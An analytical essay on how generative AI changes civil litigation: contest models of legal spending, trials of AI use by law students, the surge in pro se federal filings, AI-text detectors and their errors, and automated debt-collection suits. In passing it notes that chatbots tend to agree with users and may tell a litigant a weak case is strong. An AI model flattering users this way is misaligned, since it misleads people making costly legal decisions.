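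If AI cuts both sides' costs to $1 a page, the tenant's chance of winning rises to 50%, but the judge receives six times as much paperwork as before. In the last row, the tenant's cost per page falls by half while the company's falls by 90%, leaving her much worse off than before AI. When both sides have the same amount at stake, who gains depends on the ratio of their costs per page, and how much the judge has to read depends on the level of those costs.

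The contest also affects the decision to sue. After paying for her pages, the tenant can expect a profit of $33 in each of the first two rows, $300 in the third and about $2 in the fourth. A $50 filing fee would deter her from suing in every row except the third.

Equal costs do not give equal chances if one side has more at stake. A company that fears a precedent might treat the $1,200 dispute as worth $2,400, which would cut the tenant's chance in the third row from one-half to one-third. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings has less at stake than the client. If the lawyer pays for the work and stops when another page would cost more than it adds to the expected fee, the client's chance falls to one-quarter. Callister, Granato and Pang argue in *Expert Asymmetry* that this is why defendants in securities class actions systematically outspend plaintiffs on expert witnesses, whose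 fees the plaintiffs' lawyers must pay upfront.

The model does not account for which side is right. One way to include merit is to give more weight to pages backed by good evidence. If dated photographs of the mold made each of the tenant's pages five times as persuasive, they would cancel the company's cost advantage in the first row. The model also treats every page as sound, but a fabricated citation can discredit an argument or bring sanctions. It assumes the judge reads everything with equal care, though a real judge facing 600 pages may skim. Many courts limit the length of briefs, which stops some of these arms races early.

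### Predictions about who gains

Arbel expects AI to make legal disputes more equal by helping people who now get no legal help. Most disputes never become lawsuits because people don't see a misfortune as a legal wrong, don't know whom to blame, or don't know what to ask for. Arbel told ChatGPT that a landlord wanted payment for fixing mold in the basement. It replied that the landlord is typically responsible for keeping a home habitable, and suggested reading the lease and perhaps consulting a lawyer. Although a lawyer would learn little from that answer, it could prompt a tenant to write to the landlord.

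Arbel cites a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, found problems in contracts about as accurately as junior lawyers did. The lawyers cost an average of $74.26 per contract, and the model cost about 25 cents. Arbel judged that the tools of that time still performed worse than the median lawyer, but for many poor households the fair comparison is with doing nothing.

Others expect the gap to widen. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes software that large companies were using before ChatGPT appeared. Many American car insurers value injury claims with a program called Colossus. An adjuster enters the injury, the treatment, the lost wages and the name of the claimant's lawyer, and the program produces a score. The insurer's settings then turn the score into a range of settlement offers, and some insurers require a supervisor's approval for an offer outside that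 range.

The consulting firm McKinsey found that Allstate, a large insurer, paid about 20 percent less on claims evaluated with Colossus. Some of the reduction may be fair, since Engstrom thinks the program probably also cut payments on fraudulent claims. But claimants' lawyers could seldom afford to refuse a low offer. The median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which left a lawyer about $5,500 to prepare and conduct a trial. If generative AI makes trial preparation much cheaper, lawyers could more easily turn down offers based on Colossus.

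Walmart helped develop tools that draft answers and discovery papers in routine cases, such as suits by customers who slipped in a store. The tools also predict how a case will end and what it will cost to fight. A law firm that used the drafting software in 5,000 employment disputes reportedly cut the cost of preparing its papers by a factor of six to eight. In the contest model, if only the company's costs fell sevenfold, the tenant's chance of winning in the first row would drop from 17 percent to about 3 percent.

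Engstrom worries most about software that predicts case outcomes. A company that can tell which cases it will lose can more quickly skew precedent in the way Galanter described. The best predictions depend on confidential settlement records, which a one-shot litigant does not have. It is less clear how well the software works, and Engstrom and Gelbach were skeptical of it in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*.

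A later version of the argument stresses how little legal technology ordinary people use. Arbel calls this version "too strong to be true," though with "a kernel of truth." ChatGPT has weakened the point about access, because a tenant can now use much the same drafting software as a company's lawyer. But it has done little to reduce companies' control of settlement data.

Simshaw's *Access to A.I. Justice* describes fears of a two-tier system in which, for example, poor people have to settle for inferior automated help, or only expensive law firms can use legal AI well. In the contest model, if the tenant and the company both pay $1 a page but the tenant's pages are only a fifth as persuasive, the tenant's chance of winning is back to one in six. Markovic expects people with little legal knowledge to be more exposed to AI's errors because they have trouble recognizing them.

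State laws that forbid nonlawyers to practice law could widen this gap. Curl and colleagues describe Upsolve, a nonprofit that trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill out a form to answer debt suits. A federal judge protected the program from prosecution, but an appeals court threw out the order. It is unclear how far these laws apply to AI tools, and a company that fears prosecution may limit what its software tells a tenant while selling a fuller version to her landlord's lawyers.

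### What AI adds for lawyers and law students

Randomized trials show that AI makes trained people faster and, with newer models, better at legal work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial. Law students completed realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, and graders scored the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The least skilled students gained the most.

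A second trial tested two tools from 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students from two law schools took part. Each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations, according to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). AI improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks.

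*AI-Powered Lawyering*, the published version by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. Students using the AI tool Vincent introduced no more invented material than students working alone. Two law firms helped pay for the study, and OpenAI and Vincent's owner provided free access to their tools.

Four University of Minnesota professors published another trial in April 2026, with about 100 students. One group used AI to write a memo summarizing the law, then worked without it to answer questions and apply the law to a set of facts. The other group did every task without AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent, and that the group that had used it for the memo also did better on the later tasks.

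Both groups then used AI to revise their second memo. Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. This may mean that AI pulls everyone's work toward the same middling standard, but no group revised without AI, so there may be simpler explanations. Even without AI, a student whose first memo was unusually good or bad will tend to score closer to the average on a second attempt. Schwarcz, who worked on all three trials, also suggested that fatigue and time pressure may have affected the revisions.

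In two of the trials, weaker students benefited more than stronger ones, which complicates the idea that AI mainly rewards people who are already skilled. *Force Multiplier?*, by Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, argues that AI amplifies skill where it exists and error where nobody checks. Even the weakest students in the trials had been to law school and could recognize many bad answers, so the trials are better evidence about small law firms competing with large ones than about tenants without lawyers.

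### What AI adds for people without lawyers

In one study, law professors wrote 40 contract law questions of the kind students ask after class, answered them, and graded the answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI system had written them (Stanford University, 2026). The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. A tenant can now get explanations of that quality for little or no money if she asks the right question.

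Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the standard tests of legal AI leave out this first step. Legal experts prepare the test questions, so the important facts are in order, the irrelevant ones are gone, and the stage of the case is clear. A real tenant may write three pages about rude phone calls and forget to mention that she never reported the mold in writing, which a good lawyer would ask about. Lou and Shin cite research in which AI models often filled in missing facts with assumptions. They also cite an experiment in which ordinary people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges rated the lawyers' claims higher.

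To illustrate the problem, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice law exam questions and added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Three OpenAI models generally became less accurate. The experiment provides little evidence about current systems, because the models were small and already dated, and the typing errors were in every second word, which is more than most people make. The models also could not ask questions, as a chatbot can in conversation. The argument about missing facts is stronger than the experiment, and testing it would require tenants to describe real disputes.

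The contest model gives a rough idea of how persuasive the tenant's AI-drafted pages need to be. Suppose the company's lawyers get the largest productivity gain in the published trial, 130 percent, so their cost per page falls from $2 to about 87 cents. The tenant's cost per page falls from the $10 a lawyer would charge to $1 with AI. If her pages are as persuasive as theirs, her chance of winning rises from 17 to 47 percent. If they are half as persuasive, it rises to 30 percent. She does worse than before only if her pages are less than about a quarter as persuasive as theirs. Many tenants could produce a routine complaint that is persuasive enough, but an argument that relies on a nonexistent case might not be.

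Few people seem to check for such errors. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal problems. Most did not mention checking the advice. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to look for mistakes before acting. Others may have checked without saying so, but the omission is worrying.

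The same accounts suggest that outcomes depend partly on whether the opponent has a lawyer. When neither side had one, half of the people reported a favorable outcome, compared with 25.8 percent when the opponent had one. People choose which stories to post, and opponents with lawyers may also have stronger cases, so the gap does not measure the value of a lawyer. The accounts also don't show how these people would have done without AI. Court records can at least show how many more people are filing and how their cases end. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses them to examine whether AI is giving people access to remedies or only help with drafting.

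## The rise in AI-written filings by people without lawyers

From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of federal civil cases each year, excluding suits by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. By fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the share had reached 16.8 percent. Shah and Levy took these figures from the courts' annual counts, after removing organized mass filings.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of non-prisoner civil cases |
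|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Plaintiffs without lawyers brought almost all of the extra cases. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Easier drafting should affect plaintiffs more, because they decide whether to sue. It could also help defendants who would otherwise lose by default file an answer, but there is no sign of that in the federal figures. State courts, which hear most evictions and debt suits, would be a better place to look for this effect.

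*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and counts only plaintiffs without lawyers. Their share rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to 16.9 percent afterward. In the latest quarter, July to September 2025, it was 22.3 percent.

The exact pro se share depends on the dataset. In a second federal dataset that Shah and Levy used, it was already 14.1 percent in 2022 and reached 19.9 percent in 2025. The share rose by between five and six percentage points in both datasets over those three years. Counts for 2026 will be harder to interpret because Shah and Levy's list of case types includes habeas petitions from immigration detainees. More than half of those petitions came from people without lawyers even before ChatGPT, and their recent surge has little to do with AI.

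In all but six states, people without lawyers filed more federal cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a new policy in one or two courts can't explain the growth.

The increase was much less even across types of case. Cohen-Sasson found the largest increases in civil rights cases, where the share of plaintiffs without lawyers went from 28.2 to 35.6 percent, and in a mixed category called "other statutory" cases, where it went from 11.2 to 19.5 percent. The share rose by about seven percentage points in property cases and about five in injury cases. It hardly changed in intellectual property and labor cases, and it fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

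Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before ChatGPT. They called the half with the highest rates simple and the other half complex. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex half, and moving the dividing line up or down made little difference. The labels are imprecise, since the simple half includes antitrust and racketeering suits. But 63 percent of the cases in the simple half, and none in the complex half, belong to types for which the federal courts publish a standard complaint form.

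Vermont's federal court is an unusually clear example of AI leading to lawsuits. People without lawyers used to file about 45 cases a year there, and in fiscal 2024 they filed 1,121. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide a delayed application, such as one for a green card. Applicants had shared instructions online and favored Vermont because its court was small and fast. One Reddit user described asking Microsoft Copilot to write the petition, then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to check it. These plaintiffs had specific grievances, and AI made it cheap to act on them. Their cases added less than half a percentage point to the national share, however, so they don't explain the rise elsewhere.

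### Which people start suing alone

Shah and Levy adapted a 1965 model by the economist Gary Becker, about things that households produce for themselves, to explain why the growth would favor some types of case. A person with a claim can buy legal work from a lawyer at price *p* or do the work herself. If she hires a lawyer, she expects to gain *Y_R − p*, where *Y_R* is the average payoff of a case that a lawyer handles. If she does the work herself, she expects to gain *Y_P(e) − c(e)*, where *e* is her effort and *c(e)* is its cost. She chooses the level of effort, *e\**, that leaves her best off.

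She sues if at least one of these options is worth more than doing nothing. If she sues, she hires a lawyer when the price is no higher than:

*V = Y_R − Y_P(e\*) + c(e\*)*

*V* is the extra money a lawyer would win for a litigant plus the effort the lawyer would save her. AI lowers *V* by helping her write better papers in less time.

Two hypothetical cases show the effect. A tenant has a claim for $8,000 and a dismissed worker has one for $20,000. A lawyer would charge either of them $5,000 and win 60 percent of the time. Without a lawyer or AI, each would win 30 percent of the time and spend effort worth $3,000. With AI but no lawyer, each would win 40 percent of the time and spend effort worth $500.

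| Average gain | Tenant | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer | −$200 | $7,000 |
| Alone, before AI | −$600 | $3,000 |
| Alone, with AI | $2,700 | $7,500 |

AI may lead a tenant who would not otherwise have sued, and a worker who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, to sue on their own. The tenant's case adds to the court's workload. The worker would have sued anyway, so that case raises the share of cases filed without a lawyer but not the total number.

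If *F* is the distribution of *V* among the people who sue in a given type of case, an AI tool that lowers *V* by an amount *a* raises the pro se share by:

*F(p + a) − F(p) ≈ a × f(p)*

*f(p)* measures how many people were close to indifferent between hiring a lawyer and representing themselves. Few patent owners were close to dropping their lawyers, so AI changes little in patent cases. It changes more in civil rights cases, where many plaintiffs were close to doing so. Because the formula holds the group of people who sue fixed, it describes those who switch to representing themselves better than those who would not otherwise have sued, although Shah and Levy intend the model to cover both.

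If most of the new pro se plaintiffs would otherwise have hired lawyers, filings by lawyers should have fallen by a similar number. The two federal studies differ on whether that happened. Shah and Levy describe filings by lawyers as essentially flat, and their totals imply about 12,900 more in 2025 than in an average earlier year. Cohen-Sasson reports that filings by lawyers fell 3.2 percent, from an average of 31,654 a quarter to 30,637.

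Some of this difference arises because Cohen-Sasson averaged all the quarters since ChatGPT's release instead of taking the latest year, and counted only original filings, which appears to leave out cases that defendants moved from state court. Even if the fall in lawyers' filings is real, it is about 1,000 cases a quarter, less than half the rise of about 2,300 among plaintiffs without lawyers. Both groups filed more civil rights cases, and lawyers' filings in the other statutory category had begun to fall before ChatGPT. Most of the additional plaintiffs without lawyers are therefore probably people who would not otherwise have sued, though a rise in lawyers' new clients could be hiding some who would previously have hired a lawyer.

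### Whether AI caused the rise

ChatGPT became available to the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare courts with and without it. Both studies instead rely on a break from past trends, and neither claims to prove that AI caused it. MLex's headline, *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, makes a stronger causal claim than the research does.

Cohen-Sasson tested for a break by fitting a trend to the quarters before ChatGPT's release and checking whether the later figures jumped above it or climbed more steeply. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers had grown by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release, and grew by about three points a year afterwards. There was no statistically significant jump at the release, but by the end of fiscal 2025 the share was about eight points above the old trend. Adjusting for the pandemic hardly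 changed the result, and the rise remained after controlling for district and type of case. A gradual climb fits a tool that people learn about over time, but it would also fit any other cause that grew over the same three years.

The pro se share may have begun to rise before ChatGPT's release. In the four quarters before the release, 13.1 percent of plaintiffs had no lawyer, well above the long-run average. Shah and Levy's second dataset also shows a rise of 1.6 points in fiscal 2022, but it only returned the share to its 2019 level after a dip during the pandemic. The growth since then has been much larger.

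Economic hardship seems an unlikely cause of the rise. The pro se share stayed flat through the 2008 recession, and the share of pro se plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent after it. More poverty should have raised that share. A rise in lawyers' fees would fit the fall in waivers better, because it would affect people with moderate incomes, but it would not explain why lawyers kept most of their cases.

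The fall in fee waivers also suggests that the growth has not come mainly from the poorest litigants. They may have less access to AI tools, or may have had less to gain because the filing fee was never their main obstacle. The federal records cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Finding AI text in the complaints

AI-written text in the complaints themselves would strengthen the argument that AI is a cause. Shah and Levy drew a random sample of 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone means the 2026 rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

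The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people without lawyers. It came from CourtListener, a public archive that depends on uploads by its users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers, so pro se complaints are underrepresented. The result is good evidence that AI text is spreading in federal court, but it does not show that the extra plaintiffs used AI to write their complaints.

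Cohen-Sasson addressed that gap by studying 12,842 pro se complaints filed between fiscal 2018 and 2025 in civil rights and other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose instead of using a commercial detector. The features were sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if its average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile.

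Some people write that way without AI, so the useful figure is the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. It was 13.9 percentage points for complaints plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 points for those on court forms, which contain less of the plaintiff's own prose to examine. For the freely written complaints, the increase was 10.3 points with a stricter cutoff and 15.4 with a looser one.

Before ChatGPT, all three features appeared strongly in the same complaint 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. Afterwards the ratio rose to 2.6, which suggests the features have a common source. Cohen-Sasson also reports that the flagging rate closely followed ChatGPT's number of users. That is weaker evidence, because almost any two things that rose steadily over twelve quarters will correlate.

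The flag is still imprecise for judging individual complaints. About 17.5 percent of the freely written complaints in closed cases from after the release carried it. If the flagged share of these complaints also rose by about 13.9 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the flagged ones would have been flagged even without AI.

#### What detectors get wrong

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that AI detectors wrongly flag writing by people whose first language is not English, many of whom go to court without a lawyer. It also cites a test in which a detector's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 4.6 percent after someone paraphrased the AI text. False flags would raise an estimate of how many filings are AI-written, while missed paraphrases would lower it.

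Pangram flagged one in 800 of Shah and Levy's older complaints, so it rarely mistook ordinary legal prose for AI. This partly addresses the concern about false alarms. But relatively few of these complaints were by people without lawyers, so the sample is a weaker test for the group that Georgetown Law worries about.

Missed AI text is probably the larger problem. Detectors can perform badly on specialist writing. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4, a recent version, caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDFs. Legal prose differs from mathematics, but it also has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-written complaints in Shah and Levy's sample, the true share in early 2026 would be about 36 percent.

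Researchers also have to decide how much AI text makes a document count as AI-written. Pangram 4 estimates the fractions of a document that are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a rule that classifies a document as AI if the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. Under this rule, a tenant's complaint that is 10 percent AI-written and 30 percent AI-assisted would score 0.25 and count as human. Shah and Levy instead counted any document to which Pangram gave a positive probability of AI text, which could include the tenant's.

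A Stanford team showed in November 2026 how much such choices matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary of the team's paper *Detection Objection*, reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The complaints came from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. A researcher could therefore report almost any trend by choosing the settings after seeing the results.

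To choose settings on better grounds, the Stanford team needed legal documents that were certainly AI-written. It found them in cases where judges had criticized someone for a fabricated citation. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of these decisions, which had passed 2,000 worldwide by November, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The team combined filings from such cases with a comparison group to build a test set, PhantomDocket. Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either missed the AI text in it or needed extensive tuning.

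The team then developed a method called ScoreMix, which estimates how many new filings look more like the ones with fabricated citations than like those from before ChatGPT. A simple version of this idea corrects the flagging rate for both kinds of error. If a detector flags a share *h* of known AI filings, a share *b* of old human ones and a share *m* of new filings, the estimated share of AI filings is:

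*(m − b) ÷ (h − b)*

Suppose the detector flags 60 percent of the known AI filings, 5 percent of the old ones and 27 percent of the new ones. The estimated share of new filings written with AI is then (27 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 40 percent. A more sensitive setting would raise all three rates, so the estimate should change much less than the raw count.

A study of four state courts found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The share in San Francisco was also more than a third. Both figures exclude debt collection cases. The study was the first to attempt such a measurement in state trial courts, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

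Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of self-represented people's complaints with signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also had such signs. The overall rate appears close to the lawyers' rate, which suggests that lawyers filed most of the complaints in the sample and probably most of the AI-assisted ones.

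Fabricated citations may be an imperfect guide to AI use in general. People who submit them are often careless, and a careful user who edits the draft may produce text that looks different. That would make the estimates too low, and Stanford HAI describes them as conservative. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers. If that is also true of the filings in PhantomDocket, the method may detect AI more easily in their writing than in a lawyer's, which would exaggerate the gap between 72 percent and a third. That bias can't easily explain the increase among self-represented people between 2024 and 2026, because both years' figures cover the same kind of writer.

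An error rate that is acceptable for estimating a trend can be far too high for accusing an individual. In a Texas criminal case, Justice Department lawyers cited Pangram's results against defense lawyers and dismissed their work as "defense by ChatGPT," according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media. The defense lawyers acknowledged using AI but objected to the label. Someone whose own writing was wrongly flagged would have a hard time proving that she wrote it.

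### How the new cases end

Many recent cases are still open, which makes their outcomes hard to measure. Suppose half of all cases take six months and the other half take 18, for an average of 12. Among cases filed within the last year, only the six-month ones have finished, so a researcher who looked only at those finished cases would think courts had become twice as fast.

Shah and Levy avoided this by setting an observation window, *W*, usually of 180 days. They kept only cases filed at least that long before their data ended on December 31, 2025. If *R* is the time from a case's filing to the end of the data and *T* is how long the case took, the share finished by day *t* is:

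*G(t; W) = (cases with R ≥ W and T ≤ t) ÷ (cases with R ≥ W)*

A 180-day window gives cases from 2016 and 2025 the same time to finish, but it leaves out slow cases, including most of those that would reach trial. A longer window would exclude the newest cases, in which AI use is most common. Repeating the duration analysis with windows of 90 and 365 days showed the same general pattern.

The share of pro se cases that finished within 180 days stayed in its range from before the pandemic. How they ended changed only modestly:

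| Outcome of pro se cases that ended within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost by the pro se side | 19% | 13% |
| Won by the pro se side | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not clearly changed. Judges did not dismiss a much larger share of cases within six months, as would be expected if AI had mainly attracted hopeless claims. The number of quick settlements also rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, which is the best evidence so far that some of the new plaintiffs are getting something. However, the records do not give the terms, and a defendant may pay a small sum just to end a weak case.

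Cohen-Sasson compared AI-flagged complaints with unflagged ones and reached a gloomier conclusion. Cohen-Sasson matched 97 percent of the complaints to court records showing how the cases ended. The figures below cover freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release.

| | AI-flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
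| Dismissed, among closed cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among closed cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The higher share of first-time plaintiffs is evidence against the idea that a few habitual litigants are using AI to file more. It is not conclusive, because a plaintiff who is new to this sample may have sued before in another court or another type of case. The difference in win rates means little because it rests on about 3 wins in 47 judgments for the flagged group and 28 in 333 for the other.

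The flagged complaints are dismissed more often even though they look more professional. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI adds legal authorities but not the facts federal judges look for when deciding whether a claim is plausible. The tenant's complaint might cite six housing decisions but omit the date she reported the mold. People may also file weaker claims because drafting is easier. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a tenant who asks whether she has a strong case may be told that she does.

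Timing could also explain part of the gap. Cohen-Sasson looked only at closed cases and did not use a fixed window like Shah and Levy's. AI use has grown quickly, so the flagged complaints are newer on average. Suppose judges dismiss half of all complaints after four months and the other half settle after 16, whether or not AI wrote them. Among complaints filed ten months ago, all the closed cases are dismissals, while among those filed two years ago, only half are. The newer group would look much worse even though its prospects were identical. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases may distort the results. Repeating the comparison with a 180-day window would show how much of the 7.5-point gap remains.

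The two studies conflict less on quality than their conclusions suggest. If 14 percent of complaints are AI-written and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. Shah and Levy found a rise of three points across a broader range of cases. Average outcomes could therefore stay nearly the same while AI-written complaints did somewhat worse.

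eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) cites both studies and answers "Not exactly" to the question of whether AI is paying off for people without lawyers. The success rate per case supports that answer, but it is the wrong measure for someone who would otherwise not have sued at all. If the rate stays the same and the number of cases doubles, twice as many people win or settle. They must be set against those who spent months on a lawsuit that a judge dismissed, and against the defendants who had to pay for lawyers. Neither study measures these costs.

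The Stanford research also doesn't settle whether AI improves complaints. Dan Ho, a co-author, told reporters that AI could improve them for people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but he also worried about arguments that are unreliable even though they contain no invented cases, according to Focal News. A fair test would compare similar claims with and without AI help, but court records and AI detectors don't make that comparison possible.

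### More activity in each case

Pro se cases take about as long as before, but much more happens in them. Shah and Levy matched their cases to 46 million docket entries from the 54 of 94 district courts that publish complete feeds, then counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case. For pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158 percent above the pre-AI average.

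That increase came from both more pro se cases and more entries per case. The average pro se case generated 23.3 entries instead of 16.9, a rise of 38 percent. Dividing the overall growth factor by 1.38 implies that the number of pro se cases per court rose by about 87 percent, so the growth in cases contributed more than the growth in entries per case.

| Pro se docket entries in the first 180 days | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 |
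|---|---|---|
| Per case, simple types | 16.4 | 24.3 |
| Per case, complex types | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Per court, simple types | 802 | 2,234 |
| Per court, complex types | 227 | 413 |

Most of this growth is recent. Entries per court were up by an average of 64 percent over the period since late 2022, and the sharp climb began only in 2025. That delay fits the slow spread of a new tool, but it also means the most striking figure is based on a few quarters of data.

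Cases in which both sides had lawyers also grew, from 18.2 to 22.5 entries each. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are also using AI to write more. This resembles the contest model, in which both sides write more because writing takes less effort, and the judge has more to read. The counts do not show which side began filing more first, or how many entries were long motions rather than routine notices.

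### State courts and other countries

Comparable research from other countries is hard to find. English courts would be a useful comparison, because their loser-pays rule makes doubtful suits riskier.

In American state courts, civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know whether AI is responsible. She considered AI a possible cause because contract cases were rising while injury and real estate cases were not. She saw nothing in the economy to explain the difference.

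The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of that increase. In federal court, the pro se share was flat in fiscal 2023 and climbed later, as better AI models spread. Interest rates and credit card balances also rose in 2022 and 2023, which could have led to more suits over unpaid debts. Robinson noted that many contract cases involve either people without lawyers or frequent filers such as debt collection agencies. Law360 reports that either group could be using AI to write complaints. Collectors already filed standard complaints in large numbers, so they would have had less to learn than a tenant suing for the first time.

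## Bulk filing by debt collectors and mass arbitration firms

Companies that buy unpaid consumer debts were filing lawsuits in bulk long before ChatGPT. One New Jersey lawyer filed more than 69,000 in a year. Law firms have also filed bulk claims against large companies in arbitration, a private alternative to court.

### From an unpaid bill to a garnished paycheck

Suppose the tenant stops paying a credit card with a $1,000 balance. After some months, the bank gives up on collecting and sells her account, along with thousands of others, to a debt buyer. Debt buyers pay "pennies on the dollar," according to Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Debt collection lawsuits*. The buyer receives a data file of names, addresses and balances, sometimes with few of the original documents.

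It then has to decide whom to sue. Software can rank the accounts by balance, age and signs that the person has a job or a bank account. In The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says technology has made it easier to buy and analyze large batches of overdue accounts, so suits over smaller balances can turn a profit.

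For each account worth pursuing, a law firm inserts the name and balance into a standard complaint and files it, often electronically. Someone then has to deliver the papers to the defendant, which is hard to automate and often goes wrong. Some people never receive the notice. Others don't recognize the debt buyer's name, are afraid to go to court, or can't get time off work, according to GBH News, a Boston newsroom.

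If the tenant doesn't respond, the debt buyer can ask for a default judgment. The Journalist's Resource reports that default rates reach about 70 percent in some places. Alexa Rosenbloom, who directs a consumer protection clinic at Harvard Law School, told GBH News that the court usually "rubber stamps" whatever the company requests. Some states require proof of the debt, but their courts don't always check it.

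A judgment lets the company take money from the tenant's bank account or garnish her wages, which means her employer sends the company part of each paycheck. A study of payroll records summarized by The Journalist's Resource found that about 1 percent of American workers were losing wages to creditors in 2019. The garnishments lasted about five months and took about 11 percent of gross earnings. Another study summarized there found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were 52 percent more likely than white and Asian borrowers to have a debt judgment against them, after controlling for income, credit scores and overdue debt.

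In 35 states and Washington, D.C., a judgment lasts at least ten years, and 18 of those jurisdictions let the company that sued renew it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs*. Massachusetts allows 12 percent annual interest. At that rate, an unpaid $1,000 judgment grows to $2,200 in ten years, even without compounding.

### What AI adds to the process

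Ordinary software could score accounts, fill in templates and file complaints before generative AI existed. AI adds more where the work varies from case to case. It could, for example, pull dates and balances out of scanned bank statements or draft a reply when a defendant contests the debt.

Robinson said she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI to write first drafts of debt complaints, and some businesses sell this drafting as a service. Courts have no real way to track this use of AI. She also worries that plaintiffs could win default judgments on inadequate complaints because nobody on the other side points out the flaws.

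A few invented numbers show how much each kind of saving matters. Suppose filing and serving a suit costs $110 and preparing it costs another $120. The company wins by default 70 percent of the time, eventually collects 30 percent of what it wins, and gets nothing from the other cases. A suit over a balance of *B* dollars brings in 0.7 × 0.3 × *B* on average, so it covers its $230 cost only if *B* is more than $230 ÷ 0.21, or about $1,100. What the company paid for the debt doesn't affect the decision to sue, because that money is already spent.

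Now suppose the company can use scoring software to divide debtors into two equal groups. It would collect 50 percent of a judgment from debtors in the first group and only 10 percent from those in the second.

| Smallest balance worth suing over | Preparation costs $120 | Preparation costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without scoring | $1,095 | $619 |
| With scoring, for the likelier payers | $657 | $371 |

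In this example, scoring lowers the threshold almost as much as cheap preparation does, and scoring doesn't require generative AI. Without scoring, if templates had already cut preparation costs to $20, an AI system that made preparation free would lower the threshold only from $619 to $524. The company would still have to pay the filing fee and the person who delivers the papers.

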